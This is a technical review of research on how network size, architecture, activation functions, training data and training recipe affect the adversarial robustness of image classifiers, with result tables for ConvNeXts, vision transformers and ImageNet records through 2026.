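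Some researchers let training adjust the shape of the activation function. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that higher curvature made networks with ordinary training more robust to a weak attack, the opposite of what Singla and colleagues had found with adversarial training. On ImageNet, the adjustable version of SiLU that Peng and colleagues tested scored 33.8%, compared with 34.1% for plain SiLU. The benefit of smooth activation functions may not extend to other tasks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with SiLU drove worse than the baseline in a driving simulator.

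Singla and colleagues also varied the width of their CIFAR-10 networks. SiLU again partly made up for smaller network size. At the end of training, a network with SiLU and a width factor of 4 was about as robust as one with ReLU and a width factor of 15. Among the widest networks, the two functions did about equally well.

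## Whether larger networks kept gaining robustness after 2020

Larger networks kept gaining robustness after 2020, but size was only one of several causes. The best ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4 rose to 71.0% in 2024, twice the 35.5% of the 2021 ResNet-50 with GELU. The 2024 network had about 40 times as many parameters, but also a different architecture and about a thousand times as many training images. In experiments that changed only the size, the gains were smaller, and in a few, extra layers or filters made a network less robust.

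### Where extra layers and filters help

Peng et al. and Huang et al. found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than wide ones at equal size or computation. Robustness also depends on which part of the network is deep or wide. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports tests on CIFAR-10 that narrowed one stage of WideResNet-34-10 at a time, to as little as twice the basic number of filters. The unmodified network has 34 layers in three stages, with ten times the basic number of filters in each.

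Narrowing either of the first two stages from a width factor of 10 to 4 lowered robustness. Narrowing the last stage could raise it, although going from 4 to 2 there lowered robustness. Removing layers had similar effects. The number of filters doubles from one stage to the next, so the last stage holds roughly three quarters of the weights, and shrinking it can make a network both much smaller and more robust.

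*RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by Peng and colleagues, found something similar on ImageNet. They started from ResNet-50, which has four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust than networks with four. Among four-stage networks, the best arrangement had more blocks in each successive stage until the last, which had far fewer. Three changes to block width worked well separately but made the network less robust when combined.

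The harm from a fifth or sixth stage may come more from lost spatial detail than from depth itself. Each stage of a ResNet halves the height and width of the feature maps, so a 224×224-pixel image is already reduced to 7×7 in the fourth stage. If the added stages do the same, their feature maps are only 4×4 and 2×2.

These results are compatible with the earlier gains from making ResNets deeper. ResNet-152 has stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, so all 34 blocks it adds to ResNet-50 are in the two middle stages, where extra depth helps.

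### ConvNeXts and vision transformers

By 2022, most new ImageNet classifiers were no longer ResNets. ConvNeXt is a modernized ResNet that borrows design choices from transformers. Swin and XCiT are vision transformers; Swin computes attention within small windows of the image, and XCiT computes it between feature channels instead of between patches. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXts and ordinary Vision Transformers (ViTs) in several sizes, with a two-step attack at ε = 4. They also replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a convolutional stem made of a few small convolutions.

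Their results, together with those of two other groups, allow comparisons in which the size changes but the architecture and the recipe stay the same. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the XCiTs. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the largest ConvNeXts and Swins for a 2023 benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4, by number of parameters:

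| Networks | 23–29 million | 40–50 million | 87–104 million | 197–198 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT, Debenedetti and colleagues | 41.8% | 45.2% | 47.6% | – |
| ViT with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 44.0% | 48.8% | 52.6% | – |
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 47.5% | 52.4% | 54.4% | – |
| ConvNeXt, Liu, Dong and colleagues | – | – | 55.8% | 58.5% |
| Swin, Liu, Dong and colleagues | – | – | 56.2% | 59.6% |

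Accuracy rose with size in every row. The tests used 5,000 images, which gives each score a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increases. The gains get smaller, however. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt gained 4.9 points from its first increase in size and 2.0 from the second, although each increase multiplied the number of parameters by about 1.8.

Some of the gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 69.1% for the smallest ConvNeXt in the third row to 75.3% for the largest. If the ratio of robust to clean accuracy had stayed the same, that rise would explain 4.3 of the 6.9 points gained under attack. For the ViTs, the rise in clean accuracy would explain only 2.8 of the 8.6 points. The ratio hardly changed in the 2019 series of ResNets with up to 638 layers, so size did more in the ConvNeXts and ViTs than in those ResNets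 to reduce the share of correct answers that an attack could overturn.

The depth series had also left open whether a smaller network could catch up by training for longer. The same experiments suggest that, at this scale, adding parameters was a better use of computation than adding passes through the data. Singh and colleagues' smallest ConvNeXt reached 49.5% after 300 passes, while the middle-sized one reached 52.4% after 50, with about a third as much computation, not counting the ordinary training both had beforehand. The largest ViT also did better after 50 passes (52.6%) than the smallest did after 300 (48.1%), with about 60% of the computation.

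Size mattered much less than the rest of the recipe, though. These are successive versions of one ConvNeXt with 28.6 million parameters and the ordinary first layer:

| Change to the training | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light data augmentation, 50 passes | 37.1% |
| Starting from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% |
| Heavy data augmentation as well | 46.5% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.6% |

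Heavy augmentation means strongly distorting the training photographs and blending pairs of them. It failed when Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, which may be why earlier groups had advised against it. The full recipe added 11.5 points without adding any parameters. Tripling the network's size added less than that in every row of the earlier table.

Comparing networks by size is nearly meaningless when their architectures and training recipes differ. In Singh and colleagues' compilation, an adversarially trained ResNet-101 with 44.5 million parameters scored 41.0%, and *RobArch*'s largest network, with 104 million, scored 48.9%. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt, with 28.6 million, reached 50.2% once they used a convolutional stem and a three-step attack in training.

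Higher-resolution test images also improved robustness. The robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt with 88.8 million parameters, trained on 224×224-pixel images, rose from 56.1% to 57.3% when Singh and colleagues tested it at 256×256, even though the attacker could then change about 30% more pixel values.

### Larger perturbation limits

The bounds that Kim, Moon and Yun proved in 2025 raise the possibility that a larger perturbation limit calls for a larger network. If so, size ought to help more at ε = 8 than at ε = 4. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their networks at ε = 8 for 25 passes, and Debenedetti and colleagues had trained XCiTs at that limit from scratch:

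| Networks | Increase in parameters | Accuracy at ε = 4 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem | 3.1 times | 49.5% to 56.1% | 29.6% to 33.2% |
| XCiT | 4 times | 41.8% to 47.6% | 25.0% to 28.7% |

Larger networks gained fewer percentage points of accuracy at the larger perturbation limit, but their gain relative to the smaller networks' accuracy was about the same, at 12% to 15% in all four comparisons. These results show no sign that capacity becomes more of a bottleneck as ε grows. But a brief fine-tuning may not have used all of the larger ConvNeXt's capacity, and the experiments did not extend to ε = 16, where the original claim arose.

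### Training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the model from 200 million parameters to a billion and the training set from 1.28 million images to about 1.3 billion. Cihang Xie, who had led the denoising and depth experiments, was one of the four researchers.

To reduce the computation this required, they split training into two stages. The network first trained for a long time on small images, 112×112 pixels or less, with an attack of one or two steps. It then trained briefly on 224×224-pixel images with PGD-3. On ImageNet, a ViT-B scored 52.5% under PGD-20 with both stages and 39.3% without the second. Using full-size images in the long stage raised the two-stage score to 54.5% but took about four times the computation.

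Images collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues used a text encoder, a network that converts text into a list of numbers, and kept its weights fixed. They trained the image network to convert each attacked image into numbers close to those for its caption and far from those for other captions. To classify an image, they find the class name whose numbers are closest to the image's.

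The next table shows how they increased the size of the network, the data and the length of training. ImageNet-21K is a larger relative of ImageNet with about 13 million images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned web images. The third column counts every image processed in the first stage, including repeats, and computation is in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations:

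| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed | Computation | Clean | PGD-20, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
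| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger networks need more data to be useful. This comparison is the most direct evidence on this point, but it rests on single runs, and the two networks were trained differently. ViT-H trained with one more attack step than ViT-L in the first stage and, with ImageNet-21K, on smaller images.

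More varied data helped even when the network and the length of training stayed the same. Adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. The largest gain in the table also came without a change in network size. ViT-H rose from 54.9% with ImageNet alone to 68.2% with DataComp-1B, but this gain reflects both new images and 20 times as much training. No change of size in the table added more than 2.2 points.

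This is consistent with the overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw at ε = 4 in 2020. If a network already fits its attacked training images better than new ones, extra training images should help more than extra parameters. The network seems to need adversarial training on those extra images, since Singh and colleagues found no benefit from starting with a network that had received only ordinary training on ImageNet-21K.

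Wang and colleagues did not train ViT-B on the web collections, so the table can't show what a small network would gain from a billion images. ViT-B might have gained much of the 13 points too, or it might have levelled off early, which would mean that size and data are only useful together.

ViTs may also benefit more from the data than convolutional networks do. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million, so size may explain part of ViT-L's lead.

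### The ImageNet record in late 2026

For their final networks, Wang and colleagues added a short third stage at 336×336 pixels and tested with AutoAttack. ViT-g, with 1.013 billion parameters, kept 71.0% accuracy at ε = 4, which appears to be the best result at that limit whose details are clear. Training it took 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, 12 times as many as training the previous best network, Liu, Dong and colleagues' Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that training on the same number of images at full resolution and with the stronger attack would have taken about 20 times as many operations as ViT-g did.

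The record may have risen slightly since then. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack using computer-generated training images. Their abstract doesn't give the perturbation limit or the size of the network. If the limit was the usual ε = 4, their result is about equal to the previous record, since the sampling error for 5,000 images is 0.6 points. They also found that the loss oscillated during training, which led to overfitting, and proposed ways to reduce the problem.

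RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, has a lower top score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench's ImageNet list has 30 networks, none from after 2024, and that a Swin-L ranks first with a score of 62.12%.

| Network | Parameters | Training images | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, Liu, Dong and colleagues | 197 million | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
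| Swin-L with MeanSparse, top of RobustBench | 197 million | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ViT-H, Wang and colleagues | about 630 million | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g, Wang and colleagues | 1,013 million | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse modifies a trained network to suppress small deviations of its features from their mean. It seems to have added about 2.5 points here without a larger network. Wang and colleagues list ViT-H at 304 million parameters, which is the size of ViT-L and probably a misprint, so the table gives ViT-H's standard size.

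At this scale, only the last two rows differ in size alone. Increasing parameters and computation by about 60% raised accuracy under attack by 1.2 points and left clean accuracy unchanged, so size still helped slightly at a billion parameters.

Even the best of these networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 points between the listed ImageNet networks and ordinary networks of the same architecture. Figures in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) suggest that the gap shrinks as networks get larger, but only slowly within the same architecture. It was 12.4 points for a ResNet-50, 8.0 for Swin-B and 7.6 for Swin-L.

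### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size, its training data or its computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such formulas to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with added synthetic images. They then used the formulas to choose the best network size for a given amount of computation.

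| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, previous record | 267 million | about 70.6% |
| WideResNet-82-8, same training computation | 79 million | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16, more computation | not stated | 73.7% |

A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it by a point when trained with the same amount of computation. The earlier network had been too large for that amount. Part of the improvement may come from better data, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that data quality mattered and so mixed one real image with every seven synthetic ones.

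This result may be compatible with the ConvNeXt result, even though the larger ConvNeXt did better with less computation. The ConvNeXts had 29 and 50 million parameters and trained on ImageNet, which is far more varied than CIFAR-10. If there is a best network size for each amount of computation, the small ConvNeXt was probably too small and the WideResNet-70-16 too large. On this view, whether ResNet-152 is too small depends on the amount of data and computation.

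Under the same scaling laws, as Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) summarize them in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. No network of any size should be expected to classify those images correctly, because the original label is no longer visible in them.

Zimmerli and colleagues published a scaling law of their own in September 2025, and it is easy to misread. They tested 36 image classifiers and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change. With p as the number of parameters, their fit is

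$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} p$$

This gives 34% for a network with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. The larger networks in the sample also tended to have more training data. In a fit that included both factors, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and ten times as much data lowered it by only 0.5.

However, none of the attacks used the network's gradients or searched for the change that would do the most damage to a particular network. Nearly all adversarial training research is about that worst case, but Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work. Their average instead pools random changes of colour and brightness, geometric masks laid over the picture, altered objects, noise, blur and weather effects, and artistic renditions of the same classes.

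The formula predicts a success rate of about 30% for a network the size of Swin-L, but when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ε = 4 on a Swin-L that had only ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 0.0%. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which has about an eighth as many parameters, also fell to 0.0%.
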